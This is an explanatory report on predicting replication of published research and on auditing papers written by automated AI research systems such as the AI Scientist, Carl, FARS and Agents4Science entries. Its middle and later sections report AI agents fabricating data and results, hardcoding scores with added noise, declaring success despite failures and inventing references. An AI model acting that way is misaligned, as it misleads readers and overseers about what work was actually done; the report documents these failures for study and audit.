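Two SCORE teams asked people to forecast whether claims from 3,000 of the papers would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, in which participants traded assets that paid out if a claim replicated, so the price served as a forecast. Because most of the claims would never be tested in a replication, the team also rewarded forecasters in a way that did not depend on the outcome. The other team, repliCATS, had small groups judge each claim, discuss it and judge it again, then combined their answers.

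*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of them correctly and the groups 68%, when a coin toss would get half. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, either method would rate the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. Because the sample is small, the 73% score has a margin of error of about 14 points. The New York Times reported 132 replications and said the experts were right about three-quarters of the time.

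Expertise seems to help people predict replication less than one might expect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which covered 100 claims, experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) also found that markets could predict replication to some extent, but concluded that running the replication was much more informative.

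AI systems did worse at first. Three teams built them for SCORE, including one that was a market in which software bots traded. Because there were few replication outcomes to learn from, the teams designed their systems to predict the experts' judgments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched those judgments modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

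Newer systems can predict better than chance whether a claim will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public contest that began in 2025. In the first round, on 132 claims, no team did better than answering 50% every time. In the second, on 130 claims, all 15 teams did. Among the claims that the teams' best models scored in the top fifth, 78% had replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth.

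Both of those rounds used SCORE replications. The third used 41 claims from a separate project on health behaviour, and only 8 of the 15 teams beat the baseline. The top and bottom fifths were still far apart, at 61% and 29%, but the models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that markets combining people and AI traders mostly matched or beat markets of AI traders alone, so adding people may help.

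These forecasts are good enough to help decide which claims to replicate first. In the contest's second round, 45% of all claims failed to replicate, compared with 67% of the fifth rated least likely to replicate. In the third round, the figures were 54% and 71%. But the forecasts can't replace replication or justify exempting any paper from it, because 22% of the top-rated claims failed in the second round and 39% in the third.

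Reproducing a paper's results is much cheaper than replicating them, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they will replicate. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found only weak correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability, from −0.23 to 0.30. Education had the highest replication rate of the six fields but the lowest reproduction rate, while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproduction rate.

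### Aimed and random samples

Targeting the checks biases the estimated failure rate. In the example above, checking only the bottom fifth would give an estimate of 67%, when the true rate for all the claims was 45%.

A mixed sample can find extra failures and still give a sound estimate if the checker knows how likely each paper was to be chosen. Each checked paper is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a paper with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, because it represents nine similar papers that nobody checked. The table shows what 100 checks would achieve in a large literature with the failure rates from the contest's second round (67% in the bottom fifth and about 40% in the rest).

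| How the 100 checks are divided | Failures found | Margin of error for the whole literature |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 45 | ±10 points |
| 50 in the bottom fifth, 50 in the rest | 54 | ±11 points |
| 80 in the bottom fifth, 20 in the rest | 62 | ±17 points |
| All in the bottom fifth | 67 | No estimate possible |

An even split looks like a good choice here because it finds nine more failures than a random sample and is almost as precise. Past that point the estimate quickly gets worse, because only a handful of papers represent four-fifths of the literature.

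Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested targeted selection on 41 online experiments from one journal. In their decision market, 162 social scientists traded on whether each finding would replicate, knowing that the prices would determine which studies the team tested. The team replicated the 12 studies with the lowest prices, the 12 with the highest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between. The random picks gave traders a reason to price the middle studies carefully.

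The market predicted replication fairly well, as 33% of the bottom group and 83% of the top group replicated. Overall, 14 of 26 studies replicated, or 54%, but this doesn't estimate the rate for all 41 because only two of the 26 were from the middle group. Those two were picked at random, and both failed. If each counts 8.5 times, to represent the 17 studies in the middle group, the estimate drops to 14 out of 41, or 34%. It would be 55% if one of the two had replicated and 76% if both had. The weighting is correct, but two studies are far too few to give a reliable estimate.

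Similar weighting can partly correct SCORE's own result. Psychology made up 25% of the papers eligible for replication but 35% of those completed, while the shares of education and political science fell. Giving each field its original share changes the success rate only from 49.3% to about 50%, so the uneven mix of fields had little effect. Cost is harder to correct for, because teams took on what they could afford, and nobody knows how likely they were to choose an expensive study. A study that followed families for ten years may have had no chance of being chosen, and weighting can't correct for the absence of such papers.

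## The AI Scientist and the first automated papers

SCORE's organisers sampled papers that other people had written and published. For the first research papers by AI systems, the companies that built the systems chose which papers to show the public. The best known of these systems is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI introduced in the preprint *The AI Scientist* (2024). It does research on machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer.

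### How the AI Scientist makes a paper

The first version starts from a *template*, a working program in which a person has set up a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a *Nature* paper on both versions, describe four steps:

1. A language model proposes ideas for changing the template. Each idea has an experimental plan and scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that closely resemble existing work.
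2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in order. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. The system records each result in a journal.
3. Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using the journal and the plots. The system searches the database again for papers to cite.
4. An automated reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews of the finished PDF and merges them into one verdict.

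The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), needs no template. It starts from a broad topic, drafts proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, and writes its own code. It then runs a *tree search*, in which it tries several programs at once, repairs some that crash and builds on those that work. The search has four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best program to carry forward, based partly on performance. Picking the best of many variants can exaggerate a result, much as publication bias does in psychology. The system also repeats the chosen experiment with different random numbers. This shows how much the result depends on chance, but any mistake in the code would be repeated too.

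### The workshop test

Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers written by the second version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop invited papers about ideas in deep learning that had not worked as hoped. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

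One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as it had agreed to do whatever the outcome, though the organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful one. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. DW reports that not all scientists regard the paper as properly peer-reviewed.

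The system's makers chose the three papers themselves. Yamada and colleagues report that they picked three ideas out of about 40, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Lu and colleagues later reported 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. The successful paper was one of 24 write-ups for its idea. Three team members, all employees of or consultants for Sakana AI, read the candidates and checked their code. They required an idea that suited the workshop, code that ran without errors and did what the idea described, and correct formatting. Their selection therefore removed many of the faults that auditors of the system's output would try to count.

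Choosing from this many write-ups can make a weak system look capable. Suppose only one write-up in 20 was good enough to pass review. If the write-ups were independent, the chance that a batch of 37 contained at least one good one would be 1 − 0.95³⁷, or about 85%. The real write-ups were less independent because they came from only three ideas, but the example shows how little one success reveals about the rest of the batch. Even if the team had drawn the three papers at random, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%.

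Yamada and colleagues said openly that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived peer review, and "not what fraction of the time it can do so". They also argued that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, alongside the ones nobody submitted. This supports their claim that the AI did the work within each run, but it doesn't show how good the unsubmitted papers were.

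### Peer review and the code

The successful paper tested a way of training neural networks meant to help them solve new arithmetic expressions, and reported no clear benefit. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training data. A network could therefore do well on much of the test by memorizing answers, so the training method might have helped with new expressions without the test showing it.

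Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap. One reviewer also misunderstood the method, thinking it limited changes in the network's *hidden state*, its running memory of what it has read. The code actually applied the limit to the numbers that represent each input symbol. The team had noted that the paper's wording could cause this misunderstanding. Peer reviewers usually judge the text of a paper without repeating the work, so their approval is weak evidence that the code is right. This is also true of papers by people, but a human author usually knows what the experiment was supposed to do and may notice when the code does something else.

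The *Nature* paper adds evidence, based on the automated reviewer's scores, that the system's papers improve with newer language models and more computing time. Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer agreed with ICLR's decisions about as well as two human committees at another conference agreed with each other. But it accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024, and 52% of those rejected in 2025, compared with 17% for the human committees. Because the reviewer is lenient and reads only the PDF, rising scores show that the papers look better but are weaker evidence that more of their results are correct.

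### Independent runs

Outsiders could run the AI Scientist because Sakana AI had published its code. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the first version a template for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and asked it to make them more energy-efficient. They reported on all 12 ideas, of which the system generated ten and they supplied two as the examples it requires.

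Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including *micro-batching*, a well-known technique for training models on small groups of examples. One of the team's own ideas already appeared under the same name in papers in the database the system searched. Beel and colleagues blame the search method, which matches keywords without really comparing the ideas.

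All seven experiments that ran led to manuscripts, but four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One reported an energy-saving method that had cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 while using more memory. Another experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, and it never reran the standard method that its manuscript claimed to beat. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but missed the most serious faults.

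The seven manuscripts took $42 in language model fees, or about $6 each, and about 3.5 hours of human work per paper. Sakana AI had estimated a cost of around $15 per paper, which Beel and colleagues thought realistic for more complex experiments. An hour of an expert's time to check a paper would probably cost more than the fees for producing it.

Twelve ideas on one topic are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the experiment failure rate runs from 15% to 72%. While a student at Beel's university, Papoyan repeated the test in *AI Scientist in Practice* and got similar results. Three of eight experiments failed, the system labelled four of five known ideas as novel, and a paper cost about €9. Papoyan used the same dataset and research goal, so the similar results do not show how the system performs on other datasets or research goals.

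Most papers in Sakana AI's larger batches were also weak, by the company's own figures. The team tried four language models, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the best papers. On one template, it turned 37 of 51 ideas into finished papers, which the automated reviewer scored at about 3 out of 10 on average. The best paper scored 4, which means "borderline reject" on the scale of a major conference.

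Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a test of the second version of The AI Scientist. The computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues added errors to a dataset so that no legitimate method could reach very high accuracy, but the system reported 95% and sometimes 100%. It seems to have sometimes analyzed data it had made up, while the paper named the original dataset. Audits of AI papers call this *fabrication*, meaning a reported method or result that the code, data or logs contradict, whether or not it was intentional. Someone who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice it.

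### Carl and the Lossfunk attempts

Autoscience Institute, an American start-up, announced an AI researcher called Carl in March 2025. ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four submitted papers, and the company then withdrew them. Sakana AI describes its own workshop paper as the first fully AI-generated one to pass peer review, but Autoscience claims that Carl's papers were accepted earlier, according to Scientific American.

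People did more of the work on Carl's papers. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reports that staff told Carl when to continue or stop, corrected citations and formatting, and helped write part of the first paper. Lu and colleagues add that the papers went to a track for very short papers with lower standards, and that reviewers on average recommended rejecting each one. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, reports that Autoscience contrasted its three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three, and called Sakana's workshop a niche venue. Carl later had a full-length workshop paper accepted with only minor human edits.

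Comparing the two acceptance rates tells us little about the systems, because both companies chose what to submit. Autoscience's founder told Buntz that Carl sometimes produced more papers than the staff could read, so the four submissions were probably a small part of Carl's output. The company says it reviewed every line of code and reran the experiments, which amounts to a reproduction and is more thorough than what peer reviewers would do. However, Autoscience sells the system, and it checked only papers it had already decided to submit.

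The Indian research group Lossfunk also reported its failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required each paper to have an AI as its main author.

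The team's post, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, lists six ways the agents repeatedly failed. They fell back on habits from their training data, drifted from the planned method under pressure, and lost track of earlier context. They also declared success despite obvious failures, and lacked both knowledge of the field and *scientific taste*, the judgment of which experiments are worth doing. Drift and false success are especially serious for readers because they can lead to a polished paper that misdescribes the study.

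### Reporting every run

The 2024 and 2025 results come from language models that newer ones have overtaken. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested a later system and reported every run to avoid the selection in earlier demonstrations. The human set only a broad area (societal problems that open data could help to study), and a coding agent chose the question, did the research and wrote the paper. All five runs finished, with 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work on the first draft.

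The table compares these tests by how much of each system's output they reveal.

| Test | Attempts | What outsiders saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, second version, at ICLR | 37 write-ups | 3 papers chosen by the makers | 1 above the average acceptance threshold |
| Carl at ICLR | Not reported | 4 papers chosen by the makers | 3 accepted |
| AI Scientist, first version, run by Beel and colleagues | 12 ideas | Results for all 12 | 7 manuscripts, 4 with wrong or invented numbers |
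| Lossfunk's agents | 4 ideas | Results for all 4 | 1 accepted paper |
| Fujimura's system | 5 runs | Results for all 5 | 5 finished papers |

Later systems also use review more. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) lists review as a built-in part of FARS, a multi-agent system, but not of either version of the AI Scientist. In Fujimura's system, a model from a different company reran each first draft from its records and reproduced the reported numbers in all five. The agent then had two hours to respond to the review and revise the paper.

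The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four of the five drafts, mostly because of problems with the interpretation of results. One draft claimed that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. The agent had planned a control with scrambled data, which produced changes just as large, but the abstract left this out. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not shown that the satellite data improved the matching. The original draft would have passed a check that only reproduced its numbers, because they were correct.

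Novelty scores remained low in these reviews, at 2 or 3 out of 5. Two further AI models rated the final papers at or near workshop level, but neither rated any as clearly good enough for a top venue. These ratings were based on the text alone, and nobody has calibrated them against human decisions.

Finishing five runs out of five is clearly better than finishing seven out of 12, although the systems and tasks differed. By the formula for clean samples, five successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Fujimura also departed from the registered plan by counting a pilot run after seeing its result and dropping the last planned run. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, and all five came from the same model and instructions, so they may share faults that a more varied sample would reveal.

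## Agents4Science: a conference of AI-authored papers

The companies behind the AI Scientist and Carl chose which of their systems' papers outsiders could see. Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, was open to anyone and published all submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised it to study how well AI writes and reviews papers. Most journals and conferences do not let authors list an AI as a co-author, but Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* describes AI authorship as "not only allowed but required".

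The AI had to do the coding, figures and writing, as the first author of an ordinary paper would. People could suggest ideas, give feedback and check the output. Agents4Science ruled out papers that relied substantially on laboratory experiments by people, so the work was mostly computational.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete, and three AI reviewers scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48. About 64% of the complete submissions were on AI and machine learning.

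Authors had to disclose how much of the work AI did at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. In 56.7% of submissions, AI did at least half of the work at every stage, and in 23.3% it did at least 95% at every stage. Among accepted papers, the figures were 55.3% and 14.9%.

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop from 23.3% to 14.9% as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. Their percentages imply that the conference accepted about 12% of the almost fully automated papers and 21% of the others. But only about seven accepted papers were almost fully automated, so the difference could be due to chance. The disclosures are also the authors' own estimates.

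### Disagreement between the AI reviewers

The three reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers with known scores and decisions, but GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. The average correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.48, so they agreed only moderately about which papers were better.

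Averaging the AI reviewers' scores gave Gemini's high scores a lot of influence over which papers reached a human expert. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 each from GPT-5 and Claude. On the 79 papers that a human expert scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5 and 1.09 for Claude. Gemini's review of one paper called it groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. Since no human scored the other 174 papers, the comparison can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers turned down.

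Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who helped with the human reviews, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*).

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, and some authors complained of this in their disclosures. The organisers therefore wrote a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission and flagged those without a match. It flagged no references in 111 papers (about 44%) and at least one in each of the others. Because the check was automatic, it could cover all the submissions, and no replication project has come close to full coverage.

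The program could flag a real reference if the work is obscure or its title is garbled, and Bianchi and colleagues give no error rate. Still, invented references seem to have been far more common at the conference than in ordinary journals. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a Columbia University team's audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

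The conference's rate of 56% is about 150 times as high as one in 277, but the Columbia team counted more strictly, using AI to set aside formatting discrepancies. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* adds that the team's count of 4,046 likely fakes covers 97.1 million of the 126 million references in those papers. Still, false alarms can't easily explain such a large difference. If nine in ten of the flagged conference papers had only false alarms, the conference's rate would be about 15 times the biomedical one.

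### Checking papers against their code

An invented result may be visible only in a paper's code, unlike an invented reference, which anyone can look up. The organisers had a coding agent audit the submitted code, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the results. The *Audit Summary* for an accepted paper on investment in office buildings gives it a "high" severity rating because of a bug in the evaluation code and missing experimental outputs.

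The agent also made mistakes. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on one of the three best-paper winners rates it as high risk. The agent was right to object that the code came without any results, but it also objected that the code called models that did not exist, including GPT-5, which the conference itself used as a reviewer. The report is dated nine days after the conference announced its decisions, so it could not have affected them.

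Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FabScore*, carried out a larger and more systematic audit. Their tool, also called FabScore, gives a coding agent a paper and its code and takes it through four stages:

1. The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results sections, and every figure. Each counts as one claim. It skips statements without a number, such as "our method performs better".
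2. It reads the code, data and logs without running anything, and settles the claims that these clearly support or contradict.
3. It runs the relevant code for the claims that remain.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, its records or a new run support the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper |
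| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported result differs from what the code produced |
| No code files | The agent finds no code for the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds some relevant code or output, but not enough to decide |

If a claim has more than one kind of fabrication, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the research, in the order data, experiment, result. The last two verdicts in the table make a claim *unverifiable*. Fabrication requires something in the code or its output that contradicts the paper, so missing code never counts as fabrication. This is fair to authors who lost a file, but an author who withholds faulty code gets a better verdict than one who shares it.

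Chen and colleagues ran the tool on 144 papers, using a server with one graphics processor. They took all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones. Of the other 90 papers, 30 came from an early version of the AI Scientist, 30 from FARS, a newer system that mass-produces papers, and 30 from MLR-Agent, a 2025 system that some of the same researchers had built.

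| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
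| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends on the mix of papers. The 27 rejected conference papers contained half of the fabricated claims, and papers with more numbers count for more. If each of the five groups had equal weight, the rate would be 26%. Neither rate is an estimate of how much AI-written science is fabricated, because these papers are not a random sample of it.

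The separate rates for each system are more useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did best because of its newer models and more elaborate design, and that the AI Scientist's fixed datasets and code templates kept it from inventing data. MLR-Agent had neither advantage. The AI Scientist's rate of 43.3% is also consistent with a test by Beel and colleagues, who found wrong or invented numbers in four of the system's seven manuscripts.

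Papers accepted at the conference seem to contain fewer fabrications, at 11.7% of claims compared with 53.6% in rejected papers. Much of that gap is because the agent could not verify most claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could settle, 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected papers were fabricated.

### Mock data and hardcoded values

A language model sorted the fabricated claims by cause. Most of the 99 data fabrications came from MLR-Agent. In 64.6% of the 99, the code used made-up data where the paper described real data. Chen and colleagues think this happens when a system cannot find the dataset it needs and generates a substitute to finish the task.

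Experiment fabrication was far more common, with 1,174 claims. In 44.6% of these, the code replaced part of the experiment with a simulation or with *hardcoded* values, which are numbers typed directly into the program. Submission 220 at Agents4Science, for example, reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of trials in which the task reached its goal within a set number of steps. But the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, and the noise also gave the result a believable margin of error.

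Another 206 claims reported fabricated results, and in 85.9% of them the paper contradicted the system's own saved logs. One FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the figure in its results file was 2.2. Comparing the paper with the file before publication would have caught the error.

Some of these fabrications are probably mistakes. Wrong formulas and ordinary bugs account for 27.5% of the experiment fabrications, or about a fifth of all the fabricated claims. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding mismatches between papers and code, does not count bugs as mismatches. It also lists innocent causes of a mismatch, such as simplifying a description for readability or changing the code without updating the paper. Made-up data and hardcoded scores are harder to excuse, whatever the system was trying to do, because the experiment described in the paper never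 took place.

### Faults that reviewers missed

FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the 54 conference papers. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether the public AI reviews had raised concerns about these claims. According to the model, the reviewers had flagged only 142 of them (13.8%). They flagged about half of the data fabrications, a third of the result fabrications and a tenth of the experiment fabrications.

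The reviewers mostly worked from the text. Of the 49 reviews that raised a concern about a fabricated claim, 63.3% raised it because the paper contradicted itself, and only two (4.1%) because the code did not match the paper. A hardcoded score can be consistent with the rest of a paper, which explains why experiment fabrications were so hard to spot. Counting individual fabricated claims also makes the reviewers look somewhat worse than they were, because a single bad script can produce dozens of them, and the affected papers had 27 on average.

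A human expert also assessed the accepted papers, but 16 of the 27 with code still had at least one fabricated claim. The code audit was the only conference check that could have shown whether a paper's experiments had taken place. Trehan and Chopra say their accepted paper passed a code audit.

### How far the audit's results reach

Only papers with code were eligible for the audit, which excluded 21 of the 48 accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with a fabricated claim would be 33% if none of those 21 had one and 77% if all of them did. Authors who know a claim is fabricated have a reason not to share code, but others may have had no code to share, for instance because their work was theoretical.

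The 27 accepted papers were all the eligible ones, so their rate of 59.3% describes that group without sampling error. Applying the rate to AI papers at similar conferences means treating the 27 as a random sample from a larger body of work, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 75%. The interval for the 27 rejected papers is about 63% to 92%. The two intervals overlap, and with so few papers the difference in paper-level rates could be due to chance.

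Chen and colleagues also report that over 70% of real conference submissions contained fabrications. That figure weights accepted and rejected papers equally, although the conference rejected more than four times as many complete papers as it accepted. Weighting them by their actual numbers raises the estimate to about 77%, if the papers with code resemble the rest.

To find out how often the tool raised false alarms, Chen and colleagues asked six AI researchers to examine the claims it had flagged in 30 randomly selected papers. Two experts judged each claim independently and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the tool reported, or 98.6%. The experts could see the tool's verdict and explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. But they still rejected 67 of the 337 detections it made when it ran on a different coding agent, OpenAI's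 Codex.

Nobody searched the papers for faults the tool had missed, because this would have taken too much work, but the test with Codex suggests there were many. The experts confirmed 270 of Codex's detections in the same 30 papers, compared with 142 for Claude Code, the agent in the main audit. If the two agents divided the papers into claims similarly, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabricated ones. At that detection rate, the true share of fabricated claims in the whole audit would be about 40% or more, instead of 21.2%. The share of papers with at least one fabricated claim would probably rise less, since many of the missed claims may be in papers the tool had already flagged.

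### Comparison with ordinary papers

Chen and colleagues did not audit any human-written papers, so their results alone cannot show that AI made the problem worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility in machine learning, describes mismatches between paper and code as "not uncommon" in the field generally. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective errors in the text, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and found an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

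*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-generated papers, 247 of them from Agents4Science, with human-written papers of the same type on similar problems. It counted weaknesses in the writing, such as tables that no other section mentions and later sections that repeat earlier ones. A score combining these counts identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. However, every human paper had been accepted at a leading venue, while most of the conference's AI papers had been rejected. The score therefore partly reflects quality rather than authorship, and it does not test whether the results are real.

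*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for code. ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, singled out 742 papers as "Spotlight" papers, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. Wang, Meng and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of those 241 and kept the 36 whose experiments they could feasibly rerun. AI agents compared each paper with its code and found at least one serious contradiction in 25 of the 36 (69%). That rate is within the range for the Agents4Science papers, even though the Spotlight papers were among the best at ICML.

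The two audits used different standards, and people did not check the contradictions that the agents reported in the ICML papers. The faults also seem to differ in kind. Most of the ICML contradictions concerned details such as training settings, what a model was trained to optimise, or the choice of data. In one case, the learning rate in the paper, which controls how fast a model changes during training, was a tenth of the one in the code. Such an error can change a result, but the experiment still took place. Wang and colleagues list no category for simulated or hardcoded results, which were the largest cause of fabrication in the AI papers.

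Most of the ICML results were also reproduced when people reran the experiments with help from coding agents. Of 1,463 results, 70.3% were compatible with the published values and 12.5% were not. The rest could not be tested because of missing files, faulty code or limited computing power. FabScore verified only about 24% of the claims in the Agents4Science papers. This comparison favours the ICML papers, because Wang and colleagues had already removed those that were too hard to rerun and had more people and computing power to test the others. A fair test would put both groups through the same audit. The share of Agents4Science papers with some mismatch may be no higher than usual, so until there is such a test, the stronger evidence against them is that so many of their fabricated results came from experiments that never ran.

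## Archives of mass-produced AI papers

The papers at Agents4Science came from many authors and many AI systems. Three groups have each published an archive of papers from a single automated process: FARS in machine learning, Project APE in policy evaluation, and a set of finance papers by Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov. Each group released all its finished papers, which makes it easy to draw a random sample. But papers from one process can share its faults, so checking 100 of them may reveal less than checking 100 papers from independent sources.

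### FARS

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) began its first public run on 12 February 2026 and wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, with nobody intervening in the research. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the total cost at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. The first AI Scientist's papers cost $6 to $15 each, but FARS could run much larger experiments on a cluster of 160 graphics processors.

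The team gave FARS nine starting topics and let it explore further. It covered 67 topics, and 94 of the papers fell outside the original nine. For each project, one group of agents proposes a hypothesis, another turns it into a detailed plan, a third runs the experiments, and a fourth writes the paper. FARS also writes up hypotheses that fail, which avoids one cause of publication bias. The archive includes the plans, code, logs and results behind each paper.

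The archive may still leave out some work. At least one finished paper has an identifier as high as 328, so perhaps half of the numbered projects never became papers. We could not learn anything about those projects by sampling the papers.

Tang and colleagues recruited 88 volunteer reviewers from 583 applicants, and 55 of the recruits submitted 282 usable reviews covering 140 papers. The reviewers scored each paper from 0 to 10, where 6 is the acceptance threshold at ICLR, but were told not to penalise short papers. The average score was 3.2. About 18% of the scores were 6, and none were higher. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6.

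The most common complaint, in 93% of reviews, was about the experiments. Reviewers often thought FARS had tested its idea on too few datasets or in too narrow a setting. They were more positive about the writing and the choice of problem. An automated reviewer was far more lenient than the people who read the same archive, giving the FARS papers an average of 5.0, the highest of seven AI research systems.

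The reviewers also had to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw results. They reported a breach of research integrity in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). An audit with FabScore had found a fabricated claim in only 10% of 30 FARS papers, but the human reviewers also counted other problems, such as invented references and unfair comparisons.

Reviewers of the same paper seldom agreed about these breaches. The 47 reviews that reported one covered 39 papers. That is much closer to the 42 or so papers expected if reviewers' reports were unrelated than to the 23 or so expected if reviewers of the same paper always agreed. Either individual reviewers missed many breaches or many of the reports were mistaken. After the reviews and a brief integrity check by people, the team posted three of the papers to a preprint server. A reviewer had raised concerns about the files behind one of them.

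The reviewers chose which papers to review, so the 28% figure does not come from a random sample either. The rate for the whole archive would be 23% if none of the 26 unreviewed papers had a reportable breach, and 39% if all of them did. That range is narrower than those for the replication projects because the reviewers covered most of the archive.

### Project APE

Governments adopt many policies that nobody rigorously evaluates. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), led by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, uses AI to write such evaluations from public data. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) counted 264 papers in February 2026. Zampa's *Following the Crowd* (2026) reported 1,000 by mid-April, an increase of about 12 papers a day.

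In Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the coding agent Claude Code fetches the data, writes the analysis and drafts the paper. At launch, a person still had to provide some input for each paper, such as a policy area or a method. The project describes 11 other models from seven providers that rank ideas, review drafts and audit code. It also scans the code for made-up data and tests whether the results reproduce, and papers that fail lose points in its rankings.

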